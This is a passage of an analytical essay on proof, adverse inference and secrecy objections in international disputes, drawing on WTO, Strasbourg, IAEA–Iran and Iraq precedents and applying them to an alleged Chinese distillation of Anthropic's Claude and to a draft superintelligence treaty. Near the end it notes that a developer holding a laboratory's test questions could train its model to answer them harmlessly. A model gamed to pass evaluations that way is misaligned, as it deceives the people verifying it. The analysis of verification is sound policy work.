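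Canada argued that it did not have to answer until Brazil had made a prima facie case. The Appellate Body rejected this, because a panel may need the information to decide whether there is such a case, and a party cannot make that decision for itself. Canada also said that the rules for protecting business secrets were inadequate. But Canada had proposed those rules, the panel had adopted them with one change, and Canada then asked the Appellate Body to use them too.

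The Appellate Body held that WTO members have a legal duty to answer a panel's request for information, and that a panel may draw an adverse inference if they do not. It described the inference as an ordinary conclusion from the facts, not as a punishment. Nothing suggested that the loan information did not exist or was irrelevant. Canada had never denied having the information, the public could not obtain it, and Canada's excuses for withholding it had failed. The Appellate Body wrote that it might well have inferred that the contract contained information damaging to Canada's denial.

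Yet Brazil lost on this point. The panel thought Brazil's other evidence was too thin. Brazil had not tried to show that the loan was cheaper than a market loan, so the panel had little to which it could add Canada's refusal. The Appellate Body declined to call the panel's decision a legal error. An accuser should therefore not assume that a court with the power to draw an inference will use it. The Appellate Body left Brazil free to sue again, and in 2002 another panel found that some of Canada's aircraft financing was illegal.

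The European Court of Human Rights has gone further. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges governments to help the court establish the facts, and the court's rules let it draw inferences when a party withholds relevant information. In *Georgia v. Russia (I)* (2014), Georgia alleged that Russian police had received orders to expel Georgians in 2006. Russia refused to produce the police circulars, calling them state secrets. The judges found that Russia had not properly explained the need for secrecy and could have asked them to keep the documents from the public. They held that the refusal breached Russia's duty to help the court and created a strong presumption that Georgia was right about what the circulars contained.

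In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the Strasbourg court drew inferences from the limited access given to independent monitors and other outside observers. The case covered abuses in Ukraine since 2014 and the shooting down of flight MH17. According to Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog about the court, the Dutch government also complained that Russia had failed to investigate the attack or co-operate with efforts to establish who was responsible. Russia stayed away from this stage of the proceedings, and Global Legal Post's *European Court of Human Rights holds Russia accountable for human rights violations* reports that the judges treated its refusal to take part and co-operate as a further violation.

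The court could decide who destroyed the aircraft without relying on Russia's absence, because an international team had investigated for years and a Dutch criminal court had convicted three men in 2022. Inference was more important for places that independent observers could not reach. The judgment did not make Russia co-operate, and Moscow called it "null and void".

An accuser could cite these cases at the International Court of Justice, but they come from systems in which states had accepted a duty to provide evidence. The Strasbourg court also often deals with individuals who cannot investigate a government. The United States has intelligence agencies, its developers' logs and several ways to pressure Chinese companies, so it needs the judges' help less.

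### Five conditions for an adverse inference

The cases support five conditions for drawing an adverse inference: the evidence exists, the party controls it, the court has asked for it, the party has no good reason to refuse, and the inference fits the other evidence. Each condition raises practical questions when the missing evidence is a model's weights or training data.

A loan contract almost certainly exists, but a developer may have deleted the data it used to train a model. A court could ask Alibaba for its deletion records, storage bills and retention policy before assuming the data still exists. The court could infer little from deletion under a routine schedule in 2025, but it could draw an adverse inference from the deletion itself if the company had deleted the files after learning of the American complaint.

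Control over the evidence was easy to establish in *Canada – Aircraft* because the Canadian government owned the lender. In a case between the United States and China, Alibaba would hold the data, but China would be the party. China can demand information about training data under its rules on generative AI, so the court could ask whether it had done so. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial bodies without official approval. Alibaba might reasonably rely on that law to withhold the data, but China could not, because its own officials can grant approval.

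The request has to be specific. An innocent company in Alibaba's position would have good reason to refuse a demand for all of its training data, but not a question about whether the data for one named Qwen model contained particular answers from Anthropic's logs. The accuser should also ask the court to make the request formally and early, since Bosnia's experience shows that a refusal carries little weight as evidence when the judges have not made the request themselves.

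An adverse inference should cover only what the withheld evidence could have shown. If Alibaba refused to open its training data, a court might infer that the data contained Claude's answers. It could not infer from the refusal that the Chinese government ordered the training, because a training dataset would not normally show that. Chinese officials might also block disclosure when the company was willing to co-operate, and the refusal would then be weak evidence of what the company feared the data would reveal.

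Refusal is strong evidence only if guilty developers refuse much more often than innocent ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of guilty developers and 60 per cent of innocent ones would refuse to give their data to a foreign government. A refusal is then 1.5 times as likely from a guilty developer, and it raises an even chance of guilt to only 60 per cent. If a neutral expert could examine the data under strict confidentiality, perhaps only 15 per cent of innocent developers would refuse, while 90 per cent of guilty ones still would. A refusal would then be 6 times as likely from a guilty developer, and it would raise an even chance of guilt to about 86 per cent. But if the other evidence put the chance of guilt at 10 per cent, the same refusal would raise it to only 40 per cent. A court should therefore offer confidentiality before it draws an inference from a refusal, and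 it still needs other evidence.

### Trade secrets and national security

Training data and weights would help a rival, so Alibaba could reasonably refuse to send either to lawyers working with Anthropic. The court should then ask Alibaba what safeguards it would accept. If Alibaba rejected every proposal, or rejected safeguards it had itself suggested, as Canada did, its concern about secrecy would be less convincing.

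| Evidence withheld | What a refusal could help to prove | A safer way to examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Accused's unpublished weights | The model descends from the accuser's | A neutral expert compares the weights on isolated machines |
| Accused's training data | The data contains the teacher's answers | A supervised search for the logged answers |
| Accused's records of queries to other models | Its staff collected answers in bulk | A search limited to named accounts and dates |
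| Accuser's provider logs | The traffic was smaller or more ordinary than claimed | A random sample with other customers' names removed |
| Accuser's weights | A direct comparison would not have shown descent | The same expert receives both sets of weights |

How much a refusal should count as evidence depends on the kind of derivation the accuser alleges. A refusal to open unpublished weights should count heavily if the claim is that someone stole and fine-tuned the original model's weights, but less if the claim is distillation.

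National security is a harder objection because a court knows less about it than the government does. Britain's naval orders show that a government may plead security when its real fear is losing the case. In *Janowiec v. Russia* (2013), Russia withheld a classified decision to close its investigation into the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had breached its duty to co-operate, partly because Russian courts had not seriously examined whether the decision needed to stay secret. An international court could ask whether anyone independent of the ministry had reviewed the secrecy claim, and whether a redacted copy would be enough.

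Some treaties explicitly protect security secrets. Article 73 of TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property agreement, provides that nothing in the agreement requires a member to supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. China or the United States could rely on this to argue that a refusal was lawful. If a panel accepted the argument and drew no adverse inference, the party with the burden of proof would have to make its case without the information.

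Developers could also claim security protection for almost any advanced model, because the same system can write business software and look for weaknesses in computer networks. A court should ask why the particular file needs protection. Disclosing the weights of a model trained for military work might endanger a state, but disclosing a list of websites from which a developer downloaded text is unlikely to.

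### When the accuser withholds evidence

An accuser that keeps its evidence secret usually harms its own case, because it has the burden of proof. If the NSA, CISA and FBI will not disclose the intelligence behind their September advisory, a court can give the advisory little weight. If the allegation is then unproved, the court can reject it without drawing an adverse inference.

An adverse inference is useful when the accuser discloses evidence selectively. Suppose Anthropic published 500 prompts from the accounts it attributes to Alibaba, and all of them asked for step-by-step reasoning. If Anthropic refused to let an expert draw a random sample from the other 151 million exchanges, a court could infer that the sample would look less like distillation than the published prompts.

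Precedent supports applying the rule to both sides. In *Canada – Aircraft*, the WTO's Appellate Body cited an old US-Mexican claims commission, which held that it could take account of an unexplained failure to produce evidence by either "the claimant or ... the respondent Government". A court would find it hard to defend its inferences if it asked China for Alibaba's training data but never asked the United States for Anthropic's logs.

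American developers also have good reasons for caution. Their logs contain the questions of unrelated customers, including the resellers' other clients, and releasing the methods used to detect distillation would help others evade detection. But a developer can remove customers' names and let a neutral expert see the detection methods without publishing them. If it has already deleted the prompts under its ordinary privacy rules, the court should not hold the deletion against it, although its case would be much weaker without them.

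Classified intelligence is more difficult because the accused state cannot answer evidence it has not seen. The Statute requires that each party receive a copy of every document the other produces, so the United States could not show the judges an intercepted message and hide it from China. The Yugoslavia tribunal had more flexible rules that let a judge examine a state's sensitive documents in private. Private examination helps a judge decide whether a claim of secrecy is genuine, but it would be unfair to use it to rule against a state on evidence that state had no chance to challenge. The United States would do better to release a summary and find other evidence for the same fact.

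### A lineage test by a neutral expert

Under Article 50, the Court can have models tested without giving either side the other's files. It would appoint experts, receive their report and let both parties challenge it, as it did with the naval officers in *Corfu Channel*. This is better than having scientists appear as counsel, as they did in *Pulp Mills*, because their statements then go untested, as the International Court of Justice (2018) has noted.

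Finding neutral experts would take care, because many specialists in language models have worked for a large developer, received its money or own its shares. The parties could each propose names, with a chair from a third country, and all the experts would disclose their financial ties. They would also agree not to work for either developer for several years. Each side could send an observer who checks the procedure but cannot copy files.

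Before the experts announce their test prompts, the parties would deposit hashes of the weights, earlier checkpoints, training data and logs, so that the experts would notice if either side later changed a file. The experts would then publish a plan that specifies the test, the comparison models, the number of runs and the result that counts as positive. Without it, they could keep trying tests until one produced the answer they expected.

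The experts would next have to check that the accused had supplied the right model. If the accused had published the weights, the experts could compare the hashes. Otherwise they could send the deposited model thousands of prompts and compare its answers with those that outsiders had recorded from the public service before the case began. Even the right model is unlikely to match exactly, because in these services words are often chosen partly at random and hidden instructions may be added to the prompts. But a substitute model's answers would probably differ enough for the experts to notice.

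The model's files could be small enough to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, and two servers with eight H100 chips each have enough memory to run it. The experts could test the model in a locked room in a third country, on machines with no outside connection. If China or the United States would not let a model leave its territory, the experts could travel there to test it, provided they brought their own test software and could check that nobody had altered the machines.

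This access would improve the tests as well as protect secrets. The experts could use the developer's actual earlier checkpoint and training procedure, which an outsider has to guess. They could also ask Anthropic to train a few student models on Claude's answers. The experts could then test these alongside the Qwen model and several unrelated ones, using code names to hide which was which. If the method flagged the unrelated models too, a match with the Qwen model would be weak evidence.

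The report to the court would contain the scores, the error rates and a description of anything that went wrong, but no weights or passages of training data. Both developers could check a draft for trade secrets, and a judge would settle disagreements about what to remove. The experts would then delete their working copies. The parties would have to keep the original files until the case ended, so that a second team could check the hashes and repeat the test.

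## How the IAEA handled Iran's unexplained nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decides whether it can conclude that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons, whereas a court decides whether the accused state did what the accuser alleges. If the evidence is too thin to decide, the accused normally wins in court, but a state under nuclear safeguards does not get the conclusion it needs. Withholding evidence can itself be a breach of those safeguards.

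The IAEA's board declared Iran non-compliant in June 2025 and in September 2026 voted to report it to the UN Security Council, although at neither point had the agency found that Iran had built a nuclear weapon or moved declared uranium into a weapons programme.

### Declarations, balances and samples

Iran joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 as a state without nuclear weapons, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force in 1974. From January 2016 until February 2021, Iran also voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places a state has not declared.

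| Provision | What it does |
|---|---|
| Article 1 of the agreement | Iran accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities |
| Article 2 | The IAEA has the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all of it |
| Articles 3 and 8 | Iran must co-operate and supply information about its material and facilities |
| Article 19 | The board can report Iran if the IAEA cannot verify that there was no diversion to weapons |
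| Article 68 | Iran must report without delay if an unusual incident may have caused a loss of material |
| Article 69 | Iran must clarify its reports when the IAEA asks |
| Article 4.d of the Additional Protocol | The IAEA gives Iran a chance to resolve a question or inconsistency |

The IAEA reads Article 2 as a duty to check that a declaration is complete as well as correct. A declaration that omits a building can still be accurate about everything it lists.

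Inspectors check declared material much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. It should hold 90 kg, but inspectors measure 84. A gap of 6 kg is unremarkable if the measurements are typically off by 4 kg, but the operator has to explain it if they are typically off by 1 kg. The calculation does not show whether someone stole the uranium, left it in the pipes or measured it badly years ago.

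The IAEA relies heavily on environmental sampling to investigate places that a state has not declared. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories search these for uranium particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The laboratories then measure the particles' isotopes, which are versions of an element with different atomic weights. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium-236 is almost absent in nature but forms in reactors, so its presence suggests that some of the uranium has been in a reactor.

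### From tip-off to verdict at Turquzabad

On 27 September 2018, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. The fullest account of what followed is *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), a report that IAEA director general Rafael Grossi gave the agency's board on 31 May 2025.

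The IAEA did not raise the allegation with Iran at first because it could not confirm it. It bought satellite images of the site, which from early November showed people scraping and landscaping the ground. In January 2019 the agency asked Iran whether it had kept or used nuclear material there, and Iran said it had not. Inspectors took samples on 22 February. According to the IAEA, the samples contained processed natural uranium, and later analysis also found enriched particles, some with a uranium-235 share of up to 18 per cent.

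Iran then had to account for the particles. It said that Turquzabad was a scrapyard that might have received a used piece of equipment sold by Iran's uranium plant at Bandar Abbas. The IAEA checked the plant to test this explanation. Uranium from Bandar Abbas usually contains an impurity that the Turquzabad particles lacked, so the agency rejected the explanation as not "technically credible".

By March 2022 Iran was blaming sabotage. Inspectors had noticed an unusual number of security cameras at the warehouse, so the IAEA asked for footage of the saboteurs. Iran replied that the cameras went up only after Netanyahu's speech. The IAEA answered that published photographs, including some from Iranian media, showed the cameras there before the speech. In a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran denied that any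 such Iranian photographs existed and complained that nobody had shown it any.

In May 2025, three days before Grossi's report, Iran presented what it called the results of an intelligence investigation into a network of saboteurs. The evidence included official documents in Persian, material from Western media and printouts of two emails. The agency did not think this was enough to change its assessment.

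The agency also found that some of the particles had the same uranium-236 and uranium-234 signature as material from Jabr Ibn Hayan, an Iranian laboratory that made uranium metal in the 1990s. This makes sabotage harder to believe, because the saboteurs would have needed uranium with the same signature. But the IAEA accepted that it had told Iran about the match only recently and that Iran might need more time to answer. Iran says it received no information about the match.

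The IAEA concluded that Turquzabad had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both, and that some containers had probably been removed intact in 2018 to an unknown destination. It could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside safeguards. It had no assessment of where the enriched particles came from. Iran said it did not know either, and that sabotage was the plausible cause.

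The procedure's best feature was that the IAEA tested Iran's explanations against evidence Iran did not control, such as chemical impurities and satellite images. Its weakness is that the agency asks the questions, judges the answers and has no published threshold for what counts as credible. Sabotage is also a hard defence to prove, since a competent saboteur leaves little evidence.

### The other sites and the missing metal

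The assessment covered three more places, two of which the agency had already stopped treating as open questions.

| Site | What the IAEA concluded | Iran's explanation | Position in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varamin | An undeclared pilot plant processed uranium ore from 1999 to 2003 | It produced sodium sulphate; later contamination was probably sabotage | Unresolved |
| Lavisan-Shian | Workers drilled uranium metal in 2003 to make neutron sources, which help start a nuclear explosion | No nuclear material that needed declaring; no answer to the later questions | "No longer outstanding" since March 2022 |
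| Marivan | Iran ran explosive tests in 2003, four with full-scale implosion systems | The bunker protected bomb disposal teams; uranium traces came from another country's mining | "No longer outstanding" since May 2023 |

The IAEA rejected the bunker explanation because bomb disposal teams on an open range can protect themselves by standing further away. Buildings nearby began to disappear immediately after the agency told Iran about the Turquzabad samples. Iran blamed scrap metal scavengers.

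"No longer outstanding" meant that the IAEA had used every measure available and had no further questions apart from those Iran had left unanswered. Iran had not cleared itself, and the agency still believed that Lavisan-Shian had held undeclared nuclear material. At Marivan, it found evidence of preparations for a test that might have used such material, but it did not know whether the test took place.

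The agency also found a discrepancy in the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory's uranium. In 2003 Iran had declared how much uranium remained in the waste from its metal experiments, but the waste was hard to measure. In 2022 Iran dissolved waste and metal items from these experiments, which it had declared contained 302.7 kg of natural uranium, at a plant in Isfahan. This allowed inspectors to check the figure much more accurately. They found that other uranium had mixed with the dissolved material. Iran said the other uranium was already in the tank.

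The agency could distinguish the laboratory's uranium from the added uranium by their isotopes. The laboratory's uranium contained a known concentration of uranium-236 and the added uranium contained none, so the mixture had a lower concentration than the laboratory's uranium. As an invented example, suppose a tank held 300 kg of uranium with 95 per cent of the laboratory's uranium-236 concentration. Then 285 kg came from the laboratory and 15 kg from elsewhere. If Iran had declared 300 kg from the laboratory, 15 kg of the laboratory's uranium would be missing, even though the tank's total weight matched the declaration.

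The IAEA found a gap in Iran's uranium accounts well beyond measurement error. It concluded that Iran had possessed more uranium metal than the roughly 10 kg the agency had already linked to Lavisan-Shian. Iran corrected its accounts in February 2024 but withdrew the correction that October. This gap is good evidence that the 2003 declaration was wrong, but it cannot show what happened to the metal.

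### Intelligence from Israel

Iran's main objection to the assessment was that it relied on Israeli intelligence. Israeli agents took a large archive of documents from a Tehran warehouse in January 2018. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) states that the IAEA has the whole archive. In its note, Iran called the documents forged and argued that the agency could not be impartial if it used material from a state that attacked Iran and killed its scientists.

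The IAEA openly uses information from third parties. A rule against this would be hard to defend, since the states most interested in exposing a secret programme are usually enemies of the state running it. The question is how much of each conclusion the IAEA could support without that information.

The Turquzabad finding holds up fairly well. An Israeli allegation brought the inspectors to the warehouse, but their own samples established that processed uranium had been there. At Varamin and Marivan, the agency matched photographs in its files to satellite images and then to what inspectors saw on the ground. The matches confirm where the photographs were taken, and the samples confirm contamination, but neither proves everything in the documents about what people did there.

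The conclusions about Lavisan-Shian depend more on documents, because Iran had levelled the site and the agency saw no point in taking samples there. The IAEA compared technical analyses in its files with results Iran had submitted in 2003 and found that both pointed to the same uranium. A forger would have needed access to those results or to the metal, so the match is respectable corroboration. A court would still want its own expert to examine the files, and Iran would want to see them too.

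Iran also complained that nobody had raised some of the accusations with it, including the one about neutron sources, before they appeared in the assessment. That is a fair criticism if true. But the IAEA says it sent Iran photographs and other documents about Marivan in 2019 and got no reply, so Iran had not always answered when given the chance.

Albright and his colleagues criticise the report from the other side, because they want the agency to use the archive more fully and describe the whole of what they call Iran's "crash nuclear weapons program". They are not neutral either, since their institute has followed these sites for years and they argued for sending the case to the Security Council.

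### The resolution of 12 June 2025

Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quotes the assessment's central conclusion that three of the sites belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. The agency also said it had no credible indications that such a programme was still running. It was therefore still complaining about missing explanations when its evidence of weapons-related work was more than twenty years old.

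Nineteen of the board's 35 members voted for the resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GOV/2025/38, 2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, eleven abstained and two did not vote. The majority gave the resolution legal effect, but the evidence is in Grossi's report.

The board found Iran in non-compliance under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, which covers breaches of safeguards, because of Iran's failures since 2019 to provide "full and timely cooperation regarding undeclared nuclear material and activities at multiple undeclared locations". It separately found, under Article 19 of the safeguards agreement, that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. It also said this raised questions for the Security Council, but postponed any decision on when to report Iran there.

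The careful wording meant that the resolution's sponsors had to show only that the IAEA had asked questions it was entitled to ask and that Iran had not answered them properly. They did not have to prove when or why Iran had made neutron sources. Iran could still dispute whether its answers were good enough, but an accurate denial that it had a bomb would not have rebutted the charge.

Iran's strongest legal objection was that the board had already ended its consideration of Iran's past activities in December 2015, as part of the nuclear deal with world powers. According to a text of the agency's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), Grossi replied in October 2026 that the later resolutions concerned more recent questions about undeclared material. His reply is convincing for Turquzabad, which the board had not considered in 2015. It is less convincing for Lavisan-Shian,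 which the agency had been asking about since 2004, although the evidence about the uranium metal was new.

Iran also pointed out that the IAEA is "not a judiciary body" and had never reported a diversion. The agency had concluded that Iran's declared material stayed in peaceful use throughout 2024. The resolution can stand even if all of this is true, because the missing assurance concerned material Iran had not declared.

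### After the bombing

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran then passed a law suspending co-operation. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution.

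The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began. Reuters reports in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (The Straits Times) that this would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran had another 8,599.6 kg at lower levels of enrichment in the same gaseous form. The agency does not know where any of this uranium is now.

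Before the attacks the problem was undeclared material, but now the agency had also lost track of material that Iran had declared and inspectors had measured. Inspectors call this a loss of continuity of knowledge, and they cannot always repair it. After Iran removed monitoring equipment in 2022, the IAEA (2025) wrote that it would never be able to restore its record of how many uranium-enriching centrifuges Iran had made.

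The IAEA can lose its assurance about nuclear material without any new evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 2 per cent chance each month that Iran would move some of the uranium into secret use. After 17 months without inspections, the chance that it had done so would be about 29 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁷). For this reason, the IAEA normally aims to check highly enriched uranium about once a month.

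The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that would have let Iran dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, but Trump declared it over on 8 July. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. China and Russia had joined Iran in disputing the vote's legality, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*.

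Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports an Iranian spokesman's claim that any non-compliance was the result of the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which came before the bombing and concerned failures since 2019. The claim is a stronger reply to the complaints about access that the board added in 2026.

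The referral has had little practical force. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told AFP that it was "an exercise in futility", because Russia and China can veto action in the Security Council (*IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

Grossi wrote in his next report, GOV/2026/63 (13 November 2026), that the IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. He did not write that diversion had occurred. The agency did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant near Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June that year, the day Israel's attacks began.

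### Can threats of attack suspend inspections?

Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In early November it argued that it had no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States threatened to bomb it (Bloomberg, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, The Business Times).

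Iran reasonably fears that if it told inspectors where its uranium was, the information could reach governments that wanted to destroy the material. Israel attacked a day after the non-compliance finding, and the war of 2026 began a day after the agency reported renewed activity near the bombed sites. The United States has also offered up to 20 million dollars for information about the programme. Grossi promised to protect confidential information, but Iran cannot verify that every inspector will refuse the reward.

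Iran's legal argument is weaker. An article in Iran Daily relies on a remark that an IAEA official reportedly made during the 1970 negotiations, that the model for safeguards agreements did not formally cover wartime. Such a remark is a weak basis for an exception that the text does not contain. Grossi maintains that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances.

General international law is less absolute than Grossi's position. It can excuse a state from a duty that is materially impossible to perform, but only while the obstacle lasts. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that even a genuine emergency would not end a treaty. Iran could plausibly say that nobody can safely inspect a collapsed tunnel, but that would not excuse it from sending a written account of its stockpile.

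Iran's conduct also makes it hard to argue that inspections are impossible everywhere. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not damage. Inspectors have since returned several times to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, although Iran reported attacks there in 2026, but Iran has kept them out of an undamaged research reactor in Tehran.

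The threats weaken any inference from Iran's refusal, because a government would want to keep inspectors away whether it had diverted uranium or merely hidden it from bombers. A court could therefore treat the refusal as a breach and still infer very little from it about diversion.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq before 2003 is the clearest warning of what can happen when people forget this distinction. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and give them up under supervision. Iraq hid much of what it had. In the summer of 1991 it also secretly destroyed many weapons and kept poor records of the destruction.

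Iraq then had to prove that the weapons no longer existed. In November 2002, Security Council resolution 1441 gave Iraq 30 days to produce a complete declaration, and it delivered about 12,000 pages that settled few of the old questions. In January 2003, Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council about an Iraqi air force document on the war with Iran. The document suggested that Iraq had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, which left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for.

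Blix told the Council in February that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," though he did not exclude the possibility. Nine days earlier, US Secretary of State Colin Powell had told it that Iraq had at least 100 tons of chemical weapons agent. The American government repeatedly said that the burden of proof was on Iraq, and treated gaps in Iraq's account as evidence that it still had the weapons.

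The United States and its allies invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and reported in 2004 that it had found a small number of old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, much as Iraq had claimed.

The Survey Group also learned why innocent explanations had been hard to get. Iraqi scientists had poured anthrax onto the ground near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces, and were afraid to tell him or the inspectors. Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons. An accuser therefore can't assume that an innocent government will produce the evidence that would clear it, because its officials may be afraid to disclose it or its leader may want the suspicion to continue.

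Suppose a government with hidden weapons had a 95 per cent chance of failing to account for them, and a government that had secretly destroyed its weapons and kept poor records had a 90 per cent chance. On these invented figures, the failure would raise the probability of possession from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent. Iraq's history of deception gave people other reasons for suspicion, but its poor records were almost no evidence that it still had weapons.

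Reversing the burden still made sense for some purposes. Iraq had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors and accepted a duty to account for what it had, so it was reasonable to hold it in breach of that duty and keep inspecting. The mistake was to treat the breach as proof that Iraq had the weapons and go to war over it. By then the inspectors were back in Iraq, and on 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

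### What carries over to AI models

An inspectorate for AI could not simply copy the IAEA's question. The IAEA can say that uranium is missing by comparing the quantity Iran declared with what inspectors measured. No government has given an international body a list of its developers' models, training data or weights. If such a body were asked today whether it could rule out covert derivation, it would have to answer no for almost every large model, including Claude and GPT, so the answer would provide no information about Alibaba in particular. It could become informative only if states first agreed on declarations.

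Even with declarations, inspectors could not detect copying by checking inventories, as they can with missing uranium. Removing a kilogram of uranium from Isfahan leaves the stock there a kilogram short, but copying a model's weights or a collection of Claude's answers leaves the original in place, so an inspector could check every declared file and find nothing missing. The accuser would need traces in the suspect model or evidence of the copying itself.

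Traces are more promising as evidence. The uranium at Turquzabad could be matched to the laboratory's because export documents had recorded the isotopic signature long before the dispute. A watermark in a model's answers could provide similar evidence of derivation if a neutral party already held its key.

Of the IAEA's practices, its way of testing explanations applies best to disputes over model derivation. Suppose a lineage test found Claude's influence in a Qwen model, and Alibaba said the influence came from Claude's answers in a public dataset. An investigator could obtain a copy of the dataset archived before the Qwen model was trained and check whether training a small model on it reproduces the trace. If the dataset contained no answers from Claude, the explanation would fail for the same reason as the Bandar Abbas one. If it contained many, the investigator should take the explanation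 seriously, even if Alibaba had been slow to offer it.

American intelligence about Chinese developers could justify an investigation, as Netanyahu's speech did at Turquzabad. The finding should then rest on samples that a neutral laboratory took itself, such as answers from a model whose developer did not know the test questions. The laboratory would need to keep those questions secret. Grossi reported conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed confidential IAEA documents, a claim Iran called slander. Albright and his colleagues say the documents included questions for upcoming inspections. A developer that obtained a laboratory's test questions in advance could train its model to give harmless answers to them.

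## Rules of proof for a future AI agreement

States could settle many of these questions in advance by writing rules of proof into a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a full treaty text, one of the most detailed public proposals. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The treaty would limit the size of training runs and put large groups of AI chips under inspection.

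The draft limits the size of training runs but does not forbid distillation or copying weights, so it would catch them only when they involved large amounts of training. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Developers would have to declare any run above 10²² and get it approved. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens, training a model with 72 billion weights on them once would take about 6.5 × 10²² operations, and Alibaba would have to declare the run. Training a model of that size on the 10,750 examples that the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers used, at the same average length, would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than a thousandth of the reporting threshold, so nobody would have to declare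 it.

### The draft's dispute article

Under Article XI of the draft, any member state can complain about another. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council can have its technical staff collect documents and hold closed sessions with experts. If it "determines there was a violation", it can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks and air strikes.

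The article sets no standard of proof. It also leaves open which side has to prove what, and whether the Council may draw an inference from silence. The voting rule makes these gaps worse. The Council can take active decisions only if all its members agree, and a finding of violation is presumably such a decision. China and the United States could therefore each veto a finding against itself. The two could also agree to find any other country in violation on whatever evidence they chose.

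Other articles contain some rules of proof. Article II presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser has to prove the training but not its purpose. This would remove the hardest part of a case like Bosnia's, where the Court required proof of intent. Article VII puts the risk of uncertainty on the owner of the chips, who has to switch them off if inspectors cannot tell whether someone is using them for banned training.

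The draft also makes some severe measures easier to take than mild ones. An inspection of a suspected site requires "credible information" and the agreement of every Council member. A state may bomb a data centre without the Council's approval if it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty. It must normally try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before acting, but a state that expects a veto has little reason to wait.

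Much of Article XI comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the Council's power to propose remedies and the request for clarification, although the deadline for the latter is five days instead of ten. Article XI's voting rule for inspections is almost the opposite of the convention's.

### From a question to an inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state with doubts about another should first put its question directly to that state, whenever possible. The other state then has ten days to provide enough information to answer the doubt and to explain how the information does so. The question alone shifts the burden of producing evidence, so the accuser does not need a prima facie case at this stage.

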